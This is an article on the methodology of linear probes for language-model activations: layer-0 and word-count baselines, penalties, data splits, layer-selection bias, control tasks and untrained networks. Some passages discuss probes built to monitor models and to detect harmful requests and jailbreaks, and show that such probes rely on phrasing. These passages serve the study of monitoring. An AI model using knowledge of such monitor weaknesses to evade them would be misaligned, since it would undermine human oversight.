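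Klafka and Ettinger show that trained models move word-level features to later positions. In GPT, the 2018 model that generates text from left to right, their classifier recovered the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from the tokens after it, including the second "the". With the GloVe vector for "the" instead, the classifier performed at chance. It was less accurate at identifying which of 30 nouns was the subject, though still far above chance, and among GPT's positions it did best on the second "the". These results come from a non-linear classifier on the final layer, so they don't show how early in the network the information reaches later tokens.

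### An invented example with a telltale "not"

The following dataset is invented to show the size of the effect. A researcher writes 50 true and 50 false statements about cities, making most of the false ones by negating a true one, as in "The city of Paris is not in France." The word "not" appears in 45 of the false statements and 5 of the true ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Japan." Every statement has eight tokens, or nine with "not", including the final full stop. All other words are equally common in both classes.

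In a model without position vectors at the input, a probe at the full stop scores 50% at layer 0 because the full stop has the same embedding in every sentence. The probe cannot detect "not" earlier in the sentence, so a reader who treats layer 0 as a control would wrongly conclude that the words alone don't reveal the label.

If one attention step averages the embeddings, the probe can score "not" as −10 and every other word as 0, with a constant of +0.5. A statement without "not" then gets +0.5, which means "true". A statement with "not" gets −10/9 + 0.5, or about −0.6, which means "false". The probe correctly labels the 45 false statements that contain "not" and the 45 true ones that don't, which is 90 out of 100.

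| What the probe takes as input | Accuracy | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 at the full stop, no position vectors | 50% | Nothing |
| Layer 0 at the full stop, position vectors added | 90% | Length: nine tokens or eight |
| Full stop after one averaging attention step | 90% | The word "not" |
| Mean-pooled layer 0 | 90% | The word "not" |
| Word counts, without any model | 90% | The word "not" |

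The last-token curve rises by 40 points in one layer, although the model has not compared Paris with France. If a middle layer then reaches 98%, the gain over the words appears to be 48 points, but the gain over the mean-pooled baseline is 8 points out of a possible 10. The first point on GPT-2's curve would reveal the problem, because "not" makes a statement longer. If the true statements also had an extra word, such as "indeed", the first point would no longer reveal it, but the mean-pooled score still would.

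### Four concepts in seven models

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, report layer-0 readings of both the last token and the whole sentence for the same texts. They wanted probes that could monitor a model for abstract concepts with little compute, and they chose ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each concept they built a dataset of paired examples.

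1. They took passages of one to three sentences from out-of-copyright English books and kept 30,000 of them as templates.
2. They gave GPT-4o a definition of the concept and had it write two new texts for each template, both copying its sentence structure. One text had to make the concept obvious, and the other had to be irrelevant to it.
3. A second prompt had GPT-4o label every text again. They had checked this labeller against examples that people had labelled, where it reached between 92% and 98% accuracy, and they kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels.
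4. They removed pairs that named the concept. For ambition, this meant any word containing "ambit" or "aspir".

One ambition pair contrasts "'I aim to reach a million followers this year,' announced Jake confidently" with "'I need the followers to see this,' posted Sarah with certainty." The datasets have between 8,296 and 15,350 examples, and the ambition dataset has 11,854.

They trained linear probes on every layer of seven models: Llama-3-8B, two Gemma-2 models and four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They averaged each score over five training runs. At the last token of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was close to 50% at the embedding layer and well above that at every later layer. They had expected the low accuracy at the embedding layer because a probe there receives only the final token's context-free vector, which they considered clearly too little to encode a concept.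 They took the higher scores at later layers as evidence that the model infers the concepts.

The table gives the accuracy of their full-size last-token probes, in per cent. The last layer is layer 32 in Llama-3-8B, 26 in Gemma-2-2B and 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Model | Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ambition | 81 | 91 | 92 |
| Llama-3-8B | Investigation | 83 | 90 | 92 |
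| Llama-3-8B | Democracy | 79 | 96 | 95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Envy | 84 | 95 | 94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ambition | 84 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Ambition | 69 | 89 | 89 |

For ambition in Llama-3-8B, a probe trained on the average of all the token embeddings was 87% accurate at layer 0. The last-token curve climbs from near 50% to 92%, but this probe, which has access only to the words and not their order, already covers 37 of those 42 points. The last-token probe at layer 15 beats it by four points. With about 2,370 test examples, the sampling error on each score is a little over one point, so the difference is probably real, but it is about a tenth of the rise in the last-token curve.

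The early part of the curve also fits the averaging argument. About three quarters of the rise for ambition, from 50% to 81%, happens in the first transformer layer, where the last token has attended to the others only once. The true layer-1 figure may be higher. When Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the vectors to 80 dimensions before training, the layer-1 probe for democracy in Llama-3-8B scored 88%, against 79% for the full-size probe. The full-size probe can represent anything the compressed one can, so its lower score is probably due to the training procedure.

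The pairs did not prevent this because they control sentence structure but not vocabulary. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, the same country names appear in both true and false statements. Here, the ambitious texts mention milestones, startups and a refusal to settle for mediocrity, while their counterparts mention photo albums and a visitor to a gallery. Removing two word stems leaves these differences in place. They are partly unavoidable for concepts such as ambition, since people express ambition by talking about goals. A monitor that picks up such words may still be useful, but the differences make a rising curve weaker evidence that the model had to work out the concept.

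Their other controls do not show whether the probe relies on words alone. When they randomised either the labels or the tokens fed to the model, accuracy fell to about 50% at all layers. A probe that relies on words alone would also fall to 50% in both cases, because random labels break the link between words and classes, and random tokens replace the original words.

### The test on longer stories

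Abdelwahab and colleagues noticed the 87% and compared it to a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order. They argue that such averaging works for a few sentences but fails on longer texts, so the model's computation is still necessary. To test this, they had GPT-4o write 50 stories per concept. Each story had three ten-sentence paragraphs without the concept, joined by two sentences that contained it, for 32 sentences in total.

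They took the probes trained on the short texts, applied them after every word of each story, and averaged the outputs over the 50 stories. When they gave the ambition probe the current token's vector at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, its output rose above 0.5 in the two joining sentences and fell below 0.5 in the paragraphs. The pattern disappeared when they used a running average of all the vectors so far.

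This is good evidence against using a running average for monitoring. A signal confined to one sentence gets diluted in a long average, a problem also noted in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. The first joining sentence is the eleventh in the story, so it makes up roughly an eleventh of the running average when it ends. A monitor whose output has to fall again once the concept has passed cannot use an average that never drops earlier text.

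However, the test has two weaknesses as an answer to the 87% result. The running average used layer-13 vectors, which already include context, instead of embeddings. On the short texts, averaged vectors had also beaten the last token at most layers of the same model. The problem in the stories was therefore the length of the average, not a lack of computation in the vectors.

The stories also don't separate a concept the model worked out from words it recently processed. Attention can weight nearby tokens more heavily than distant ones. If the vector at the current token holds a weighted average of the last sentence or so, a probe for ambitious words would produce the same rise and fall. The missing comparison is an average of layer-0 embeddings over the current sentence only. Like the short examples, the joining sentences came from a prompt that asked for the concept to be obvious and ruled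 out a few explicit words, so this baseline might do well. If the baseline stayed flat while the layer-13 output rose and fell, the reply would hold.

### Matching the baseline to the reading position

A word baseline should have access to the same words as the probe. A last-token probe in the middle layers has access to the whole text, because attention can have carried information from every earlier token to the last position. At layer 0, the last token's vector contains information about only that token. The right baseline therefore depends on which token positions the probe reads in the later layers.

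| Reading in the later layers | What layer 0 tests at the same reading | Baseline for the words |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, identical in every text | Nothing; the score equals the majority share | Mean-pooled layer 0 over the whole text |
| Last token, different between texts | Whether the final token alone predicts the label | Mean-pooled layer 0 over the whole text |
| Last token, model with position vectors at the input | Length, plus the final token if it varies | Mean-pooled token embeddings without the position vectors, and a classifier on length alone |
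| Mean pooling | Whether the words predict the label | The first point of the curve itself |
| Max pooling (largest value of each coordinate over all tokens) | Whether the presence of certain words predicts the label | Max-pooled and mean-pooled layer 0 |
| Current token in a long text | Whether that token alone predicts the label | Mean-pooled layer 0 over the current sentence or a similar window |

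The best reading depends on the label, so no single baseline suits every study. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token separated the classes better than max pooling for truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token did best for environmental themes and max pooling did best for social and governance themes. A researcher who tries several readings and keeps the best one should compute the layer-0 baseline for that reading, and also for mean pooling if the best reading is a different one.

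The layer-0 score is still worth computing as a check on the code. If every text ends in the same token and the model adds no position vectors, this score must equal the majority share exactly. Any other score means that the layer-0 vectors vary when they should not. Some texts may end in a token that merges the full stop with a closing quotation mark, or the software may be labelling the first transformer layer's output as layer 0.

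Bollepally and colleagues left the start token and the padding (filler tokens that make texts equally long) out of the average for their mean-pooled baseline. This is sensible, since a start token with a fixed vector contributes 1/n of an average over n tokens and so reveals the text's length. An average of embeddings also ignores word order, so it cannot represent local patterns such as "not in", which early layers can assemble. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) plots its layer curves beside a baseline that covers such patterns, a classifier on sequences of three to five characters from the text, which also picks up word endings and some pairs of neighbouring short words.

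A plot of a last-token curve works best with two horizontal lines, one at the mean-pooled layer-0 score and a lower one at the majority share. If the lines coincide, single words carry little linear signal about the label, and something else must explain the rise at the last token, such as length, word combinations or the property itself. In the ambition data, the layer-0 line would be at 87%, above the last-token score at layer 1.

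## Fitting the probes and running comparison curves

A rise in an accuracy curve is a difference in accuracy between layers, so treating layers differently can create or hide one. Layer numbering, vector scaling, data splits and the choice of which layer to report can all have this effect. Once the procedure is the same at every layer, the researcher can repeat it with arbitrary labels, an untrained network or a smaller model to see how much of the rise still appears.

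### Which layer is number 0

The Transformers library, a common tool for running open models, can return a list, `hidden_states`, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes as the output of the embedding layer plus the output of each transformer layer. A 32-layer model therefore returns 33 entries, and entry 0 is the embedding layer. The library keeps the transformer layers themselves in another list, `model.layers`, which starts at the first transformer layer, so the output of `model.layers[0]` is entry 1 of `hidden_states`. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) collects its vectors from `model.layers`, so its curves have no embedding-layer point.

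In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) took 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four sentence patterns, such as "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top". They trained probes to name the pattern from a single token's vector. Every probe scored at or near chance (25%) at "layer 1" and above 90% at layer 2. Their methods section defines layer 0 as the input embedding, but the probe results start at layer 1.

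If "layer 1" is really the embedding layer, chance accuracy is guaranteed for one of their tokens, a marker that BERT puts at the start of every sentence. The jump would then happen in the first transformer layer, not the second. But neither numbering explains the score at the object. In the "fought his way" sentences, the object is presumably always the word "way". A probe that detected only this word would classify those 200 sentences correctly and a third of the other 600 by guessing, for an accuracy of 50%. The word's embedding is in the vector at layer 0 and remains part of the sum after the first transformer layer, so a score near 25% suggests a fault in how they extracted or plotted that point. A researcher can catch such faults by comparing a few "layer 0" vectors with the matching rows of the embedding table.

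### Scaling and penalties

Most linear probes minimise their error on the training examples plus a penalty on large weights, a technique called regularisation:

cost = average error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The penalty keeps the probe from relying heavily on chance patterns, but its effect depends on the scale of the vectors. If the vectors at layer 0 are ten times smaller than those at layer 15, the layer-0 probe needs weights ten times larger to give the same outputs, so its penalty is a hundred times larger. With one λ for all layers, the accuracy curve could rise simply because the vectors grow.

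The usual remedy is to standardise each layer separately by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, with both computed from the training examples only. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) does this with the same λ at twelve evenly spaced layers, including the embedding layer. Jalal-Kamali (2026) chose λ by nested cross-validation in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a researcher trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been the test set. The nested version runs a second cross-validation inside each training set to choose settings such as λ, so the test examples never influence them.

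Small differences between layers can also come from the probe's random starting weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained the same neural-network probe on ELMo's two contextual layers. With one random seed the first layer scored higher (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another the second did (97.48% against 97.38%). Penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, so it avoids this problem if the software runs to convergence.

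### When a probe can fit any labels

Suppose that a study has 1,116 labelled statements and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Unless one statement's vector is an exact weighted sum of the others, every statement i has a private direction d(i) for which d(i) · h(i) = 1 and d(i) · h(j) = 0 for all other statements j. The researcher can add these directions up, with y = +1 for true and −1 for false:

w = y(1) d(1) + y(2) d(2) + … + y(1116) d(1116)

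Then w · h(i) = y(i) for every statement, so the probe is 100% accurate on its training data. This would be true for any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss.

Probes normally fit their training data well. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers, and a linear classifier separated the training data perfectly in 152 of the 168 cases. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which used small neural networks as probes, 591 probes fitted their training data well, but 426 of those collapsed on test data.

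Held-out accuracy doesn't have this problem, because a probe that has fitted labels assigned by coin toss is still expected to score 50% on new examples. But held-out accuracy does have sampling error. If the researcher holds out a fifth of the 1,116 statements, the 95% interval is about four points either way for a score of 90% and nearly seven for a score of 50%.

Cross-validation tests every statement once, which narrows the interval, but by less than the number of statements suggests. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that the scores are not independent, because each probe trains on labels that are used to test the others, and widens the noise scale by a factor of 1.4 to correct for this. For 558 true and 558 false statements with no signal, the standard deviation of the AUROC is 0.017 for a fixed probe and 0.024 after widening, so a result needs to reach about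 0.54 rather than 0.53 to count as above chance at the 5% level.

With so few examples, a low held-out score may also reflect a poor estimate of the direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares trained probes with a simpler rule that assigns each vector to the nearer of the two class averages. On GPT-2 this rule reached an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100, and it matched or beat the trained probe at every size. Jalal-Kamali fitted directions on two separate halves of 100 prompts. The class-average directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means identical), while directions from a penalised regression had 0.29. A second curve from class averages takes almost no extra compute and shows whether a low point is due to the layer or the fitting method.

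### Splitting by topic, pair or vocabulary

A random split may put "The city of Paris is in France" in the training set and "The city of Paris is in Japan" in the test set. A probe that learned to answer "true" whenever it detects "Paris" gets the second statement wrong, and such errors push its accuracy below 50%. If the dataset contains several paraphrases of the same true statement, the same rule raises its accuracy. Words are easiest to decode from the early layers, so either effect distorts the start of the curve more than the middle.

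The remedy is to keep related examples on the same side of the split. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the two members of each pair together. *Character Information in Language Models* assigns whole query words to folds, and *Inside-Out* (2025) filters its training questions so that none shares a fact with the test set. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors, goes further and holds out one type of error at a time.

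The wording-only baseline needs the same split as the probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) defines a transfer floor as the score of a wording-only classifier that trains on the same source dataset as the probe and then runs unchanged on the target. In its calculation for Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, a wording-only classifier trained on "larger than" statements scored 0% on "smaller than" statements, because the wording that goes with "true" in the first set goes with "false" in the second. The published probe scored 7% in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 55% in the 70-billion one. The second score is only 5 points above chance, but it is 55 points above what the wording alone would give.

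### Reporting the best layer

Picking the layer with the highest measured accuracy favors layers whose scores are high partly by chance, so the peak is overstated on average. Layer 0 isn't chosen this way, so the measured gain from layer 0 to the peak is also overstated, even if the accuracy estimate for each layer is unbiased.

The size of the bias varies widely. In *Character Information in Language Models*, it ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, found a mean drop of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191 when it chose the layer on validation data instead of test data. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the last layer under test selection but clearly lost to it under validation selection.

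Nested cross-validation also removes this bias if the inner loop chooses the layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this method on 444 programming tasks over 50 random splits. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but only 16 times, and layer 29 was chosen 13 times, so the best layer in that study is better understood as a region than as a single layer.

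The data used to choose the layer also affects transfer results. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook style and tested them on other styles. The average loss in AUROC was 0.160 when the layer was chosen using only textbook data, and 0.080 when it was chosen using data from all the styles.

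A significance test also has to repeat the choice of layer each time the labels are shuffled. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) shuffled their labels 200 times and each time took the highest accuracy over five depths of a small model, after replacing any accuracy below 50% with 100% minus that accuracy. One shuffle in twenty reached 92.9% or more. The case is extreme because they had few independent texts, but in that set-up a best-layer accuracy of 90% would not be significant at the 5% level.

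### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task has arbitrary labels that a probe can learn only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang built one for part-of-speech tagging, where the real task is to choose among 45 tags for each word.

1. For every word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how common each tag is.
2. They gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context.
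3. They trained the same kind of probe on these labels and tested it on new sentences, most of whose words had occurred in training.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. High selectivity means the probe can do the real task but can't easily memorise an arbitrary list of words. A linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer had a selectivity of 26.0 and a neural-network probe had only 4.5, although their accuracies on the real task were 97.2% and 97.3%.

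| Vectors | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer is more selective only because control accuracy is 6.0 points lower there. Real accuracy is also lower, by 0.6 points, so selectivity rises by 5.4. The table therefore shows that a probe on the second layer has less access to word identity and does almost as well without it, not that the layer holds more grammar. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective with all their probes, but in their results for predicting which word depends on which, the linear-style probe is slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2).

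A selectivity curve tends to rise with depth for the same reason. In Voita and Titov's replication with a larger neural-network probe, control accuracy was 96.3% at layer 0, 91.9% at layer 1 and 89.4% at layer 2. Real accuracy at layer 0 was 93.7%, so selectivity was −2.6. They proposed measuring how many bits it takes to encode the labels instead. The researcher trains a probe on a tiny part of the data, uses its probabilities to encode the labels of the next part, retrains on everything so far and repeats until the data runs out. Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer, so a pattern that takes many examples to learn needs more bits. At layer 0 the control labels took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173, although the control accuracy was higher.

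Most studies of whole sentences shuffle the labels instead, which doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise. Shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new examples, so a sound procedure scores at chance on held-out data whatever the probe's capacity. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question a random answer, calls this a control task and attributes any above-chance score to the probe's capacity. But even a very powerful probe would score at chance on held-out questions, so selectivity becomes little more than accuracy minus chance. A closer equivalent of a control task for the city statements would randomly assign "true" or "false" to each city, use that label for every statement about the city, and test the probe on new statements about the same cities.

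Shuffled labels are still useful for finding leaks and for measuring how well a probe can score by chance. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes predicted a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions. The main probe, which learns how to weight the token positions, scored 87.98% at its best layer and 28.24% with random labels, a few points above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. An ordinary linear probe reached 31.85%, almost seven points above guessing but less than four above the random-label result.

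Neither kind of arbitrary label rules out a lexical shortcut. If "not" marks most of the false statements, a probe easily learns to detect that one word but fails to memorise thousands of random labels, so its selectivity is high. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes for benchmark questions that a model saw in training, therefore requires a two-part control consisting of random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets.

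### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as the model but random weights. Those weights encode no facts or grammar, yet probe accuracy can still rise across the layers. Random initial weights are small, so the attention scores are close to zero for every token and the attention weights are nearly equal. An untrained transformer layer therefore performs roughly the averaging step that carries information about a sentence's words to its full stop. The matrix M in that step is random, but a random matrix rarely erases the directions that a probe needs.

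Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embedding layer and replaced all the weights above it with random matrices. ELMo is a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word, so even the random version mixes context into each vector. They probed both versions on seven tasks. The table gives accuracy at the first contextual layer. Its last column gives the random network's gain over layer 0 as a share of the trained network's gain.

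| Task | Layer 0 | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 68% |
| Types of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 16% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 72% |
| Types of named entity | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 44% |
| Semantic roles (who did what) | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 31% |
| Coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing) | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 27% |
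| Relations between two phrases | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 69% |

On three of the seven tasks, random mixing reproduced about two thirds or more of the rise. The random network's second layer scored almost exactly the same as its first on every task, so a change between higher layers is better evidence of training than the increase from layer 0 to layer 1.

Rupa and Andy ran the same kind of control on Pythia-70M, a six-layer transformer. They wanted to know whether a model's vectors distinguish passages it has memorised, such as the opening of the MIT software licence. They trained probes to separate memorised passages from paraphrases and tested them on an unseen passage. Any two sets of texts differ somewhat in wording, so they subtracted the accuracy of a probe that separates two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. If the remaining gap measured only memorisation, it would be zero in an untrained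 network.

The mean gap over the transformer layers was +0.323 in the trained model and +0.188 in the untrained one, so more than half of the trained model's gap appeared without any training. The untrained gap was largest after the first transformer layer, at +0.327, and fell to −0.042 at the last. The trained gap peaked at +0.643 at depth 4, and this peak is therefore much stronger evidence of memorisation than the trained mean. Trained GPT-2 Medium had a mean gap of +0.191, about the same as the untrained Pythia, which is hard to interpret without an untrained GPT-2 for comparison.

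How much of a probe's accuracy an untrained network can account for varies with the data. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) probed 164 contrasts in the residual stream and found a median accuracy of 0.653 in the untrained network and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, the largest advantage of a middle layer over the last layer was 0.202. This advantage also appeared in the untrained network, so it came from the architecture.

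A probe that scores well on an untrained network may be reading more than individual words. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze random two-layer transformers and trained only the output layer, which resembles fitting a probe. These networks were 92.3% accurate at deciding whether a string of brackets balances, which depends partly on the brackets' order. At adding two numbers modulo 199, they were 0.4% accurate on new sums, no better than guessing. Random layers expose some combinations of tokens and miss others, so subtracting an untrained network's accuracy curve from a trained network's can also remove a little genuine computation.

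### A smaller model on the same prompts

Jalal-Kamali used a small trained model to estimate how much the prompt alone reveals. He gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests that conflict mildly with commonly trained values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise, and it answered 42 with a clarifying question. He then trained probes on the last token before the reply, at every fourth transformer layer, to predict which requests would get a clarifying question.

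Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the two classes so that chance is 0.5, was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards, with a peak of 0.866. "Layer 0" must be the output of the first transformer layer, because the embedding of a fixed chat-formatting token would give exactly 0.5. Jalal-Kamali also reran the procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. He reports that the probes at every layer from 4 onwards did better than their shuffled runs, which implies that the probe at layer 0 did not clearly do better than its own.

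He then trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which had not produced these replies. The probe reached 0.72 at the deepest layer he tried. Vague requests invite clarifying questions, and any competent language model represents vagueness, so this score estimates how well someone could predict the replies from the prompts alone, without knowing anything about the larger model. It is about 60% of the way from chance to the peak.

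The remaining gap of about 14 points could mean that the larger model's vectors contain information about its upcoming reply. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that they could also represent the same prompts in more detail. The probe on the larger model also had more input dimensions, and its score is the best of about twenty layers. With 100 prompts, the sampling error is roughly seven points either way on the higher score and nine on the lower. A stronger comparison would use another model of similar size whose replies to the same prompts differ.

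### What each comparison leaves open

| Comparison curve | What a gap above it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, new test examples | Leaks, coding errors, and luck in choosing a layer if each shuffle repeats the choice | Every real pattern in the data, including single words |
| Arbitrary label for each word, same words in the test | A probe that could learn any word list equally well | Shortcuts that depend on a few words |
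| Random layers above trained embeddings | A rise that comes only from mixing tokens | Which trained property causes the rest |
| All weights random | A rise that the architecture alone produces | Whether the trained embeddings or the trained layers matter |
| Smaller trained model | A label that a weaker reader of the same text predicts equally well | A better reading of the text by the larger model |
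| Mean-pooled embeddings | Single words as the whole explanation | Word combinations and any other computed property |

The comparison curves need the same splits, standardisation and choice of penalty as the main curve. They should also be plotted at every depth, since a single average over depth would have hidden the difference between the two Pythia profiles. An untrained network needs several random initialisations, because any one of them may be unusually easy or hard to probe.

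## High accuracy already at the embedding layer

Some accuracy curves start close to their peak. In Abdelwahab and colleagues' data, for example, a mean-pooled probe for ambition is already 87% accurate at layer 0, so the words in that dataset predict the label before any transformer layer has run.

High accuracy at the embedding layer shows that the words predict the label, but not why. The dataset may contain an artefact, a difference in wording between the classes that is unrelated to the property and wouldn't recur in other texts. If so, the researcher has to fix the dataset. The property may instead be largely a matter of word meaning, as when the label marks an adjective as positive or negative. That is a real finding about the embedding table, but it leaves little for the middle layers to add. Or the words may be a partial cue, enough for some texts but not for others, in which case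 the middle layers could still add something.

### When the two classes come from different sources

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that detect harmful requests. Following earlier work, they took harmless prompts from one public collection and harmful ones from another, and trained a classifier on the last token's vector. On held-out prompts from the same collections, it was more than 98% accurate for every model they tried. But a classifier trained only on counts of words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

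They also compared three depths in three models. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The unseen collection contains only harmful requests, so a score of 23.3 means the probe missed more than three quarters of them.

| Layer | Same collections (%) | Unseen harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 97.9 | 23.3 |
| Middle | 99.6 | 31.7 |
| Last | 99.5 | 41.7 |

The paper describes the first layer as "after embedding", so it is probably the output of the first transformer layer. In the first column, accuracy at this layer is within two points of the peak. The second column shows that neither accuracy measured harmfulness in a form that carries over to new text.

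To find out what the probes relied on, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the share fell to 17% or less. Much of the signal therefore came from the phrasing of requests in the harmful collections. The probes also responded to certain words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

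Each of these test sets contains a single class, so a badly placed cut-off could explain part of the collapse. An AUROC on mixed data would have separated that effect from a real failure to distinguish the classes. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on each of four datasets, including the unseen harmful requests. The probes did not need to detect harmfulness, because style was enough to separate the two collections.

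### When the words mean the label

*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026), a June post on a personal blog, gives a small, clean example of high accuracy at the embedding layer without any such fault. Leung trained mean-pooled linear probes on Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 26 transformer layers, to tell positive adjectives from negative ones in fixed sentence templates. The 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts shared no adjectives.

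Accuracy was 1.000 at layer 0 and stayed there for most of the model, then dipped to between 0.96 and 0.98 in the deepest layers. The probe can't have memorised the test adjectives, since it was never trained on them. It could still classify them because words with similar meanings have nearby vectors, so a probe that learns to give "wonderful" a high score will also give "glorious" a high score.

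A split by vocabulary therefore stops a probe from succeeding by memorising particular words, but the probe can still use meaning that the embedding table already holds. A classifier on word counts has no weight for a word it has never seen, so it should score near chance on Leung's test adjectives, while the embedding probe scored 100%. Running both on the same split helps show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorised words and how much from meaning in the embedding table.

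The test set had only 48 prompts, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 93%, or lower if the same few adjectives recur across templates. Leung reports a selectivity of up to 0.73, with shuffled labels as the control. Since the real accuracy was 1.000, the control probe must have scored about 0.27, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. A control that far from chance is noisy, and averaging over many shuffles would be more reliable. Neither problem changes the conclusion that layer 0 was enough for this task.

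Larger studies also find sentiment close to the input. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) took a sentiment direction from the first layer of GPT2-small's residual stream and scored ordinary web text with it. The tokens at the two extremes were recognisably positive and negative, and the large middle group was neutral. A sentiment word's score flipped in later layers if the context negated it.

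The same caution applies to facts about the world. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses static word vectors trained on Wikipedia as a baseline for studies that decode place and time from language models, and provides code to run it on any labelled set of items. If the static vector for a person's name predicts the century they lived in, a high layer-0 score for dates reflects how people write about that person.

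High accuracy at the embedding layer is fine for some purposes, such as detecting harmful text. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that weighted word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). If such a detector also works on new sources, it is useful and takes less compute than a probe, but its accuracy isn't evidence about what the model computes.

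### A label that no single word predicts

Leung then changed the label to the sentiment of the whole phrase, so that the embedding table could not supply it. This label is the XOR (exclusive or) of the adjective's polarity and negation, so a phrase is negative if either the adjective is negative or the phrase contains "not", but positive if both are true.

The four cases below use an invented template. Every word again has a fixed score, and the classifier outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. Let r be the total for "The film was" plus the classifier's constant.

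| Text | Correct label | What the scores must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| The film was wonderful | Positive | r + wonderful > 0 |
| The film was not terrible | Positive | r + not + terrible > 0 |
| The film was not wonderful | Negative | r + not + wonderful < 0 |
| The film was terrible | Negative | r + terrible < 0 |

As with Paris and Tokyo, no choice of scores gets all four right. The first two lines add up to 2r + not + wonderful + terrible > 0, but the last two add up to the same expression < 0. Mean pooling doesn't help, because a mean-pooled probe also gives each word a fixed score.

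A rule that adds up a score for each word can still get three of the four cases right. If "wonderful" scores +1, "terrible" −1, "not" −2 and r is 0, the only mistake is "not terrible". The highest accuracy such a rule can reach is therefore 75%, not 50%. Logistic regression on word counts doesn't find this rule when the four cases are equally common, because every word then occurs equally often in both classes and the average loss is lowest when all the weights are zero.

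Leung trained on 192 prompts and tested on 64. The word-count baseline scored at chance. The probes on Gemma's vectors scored as follows:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

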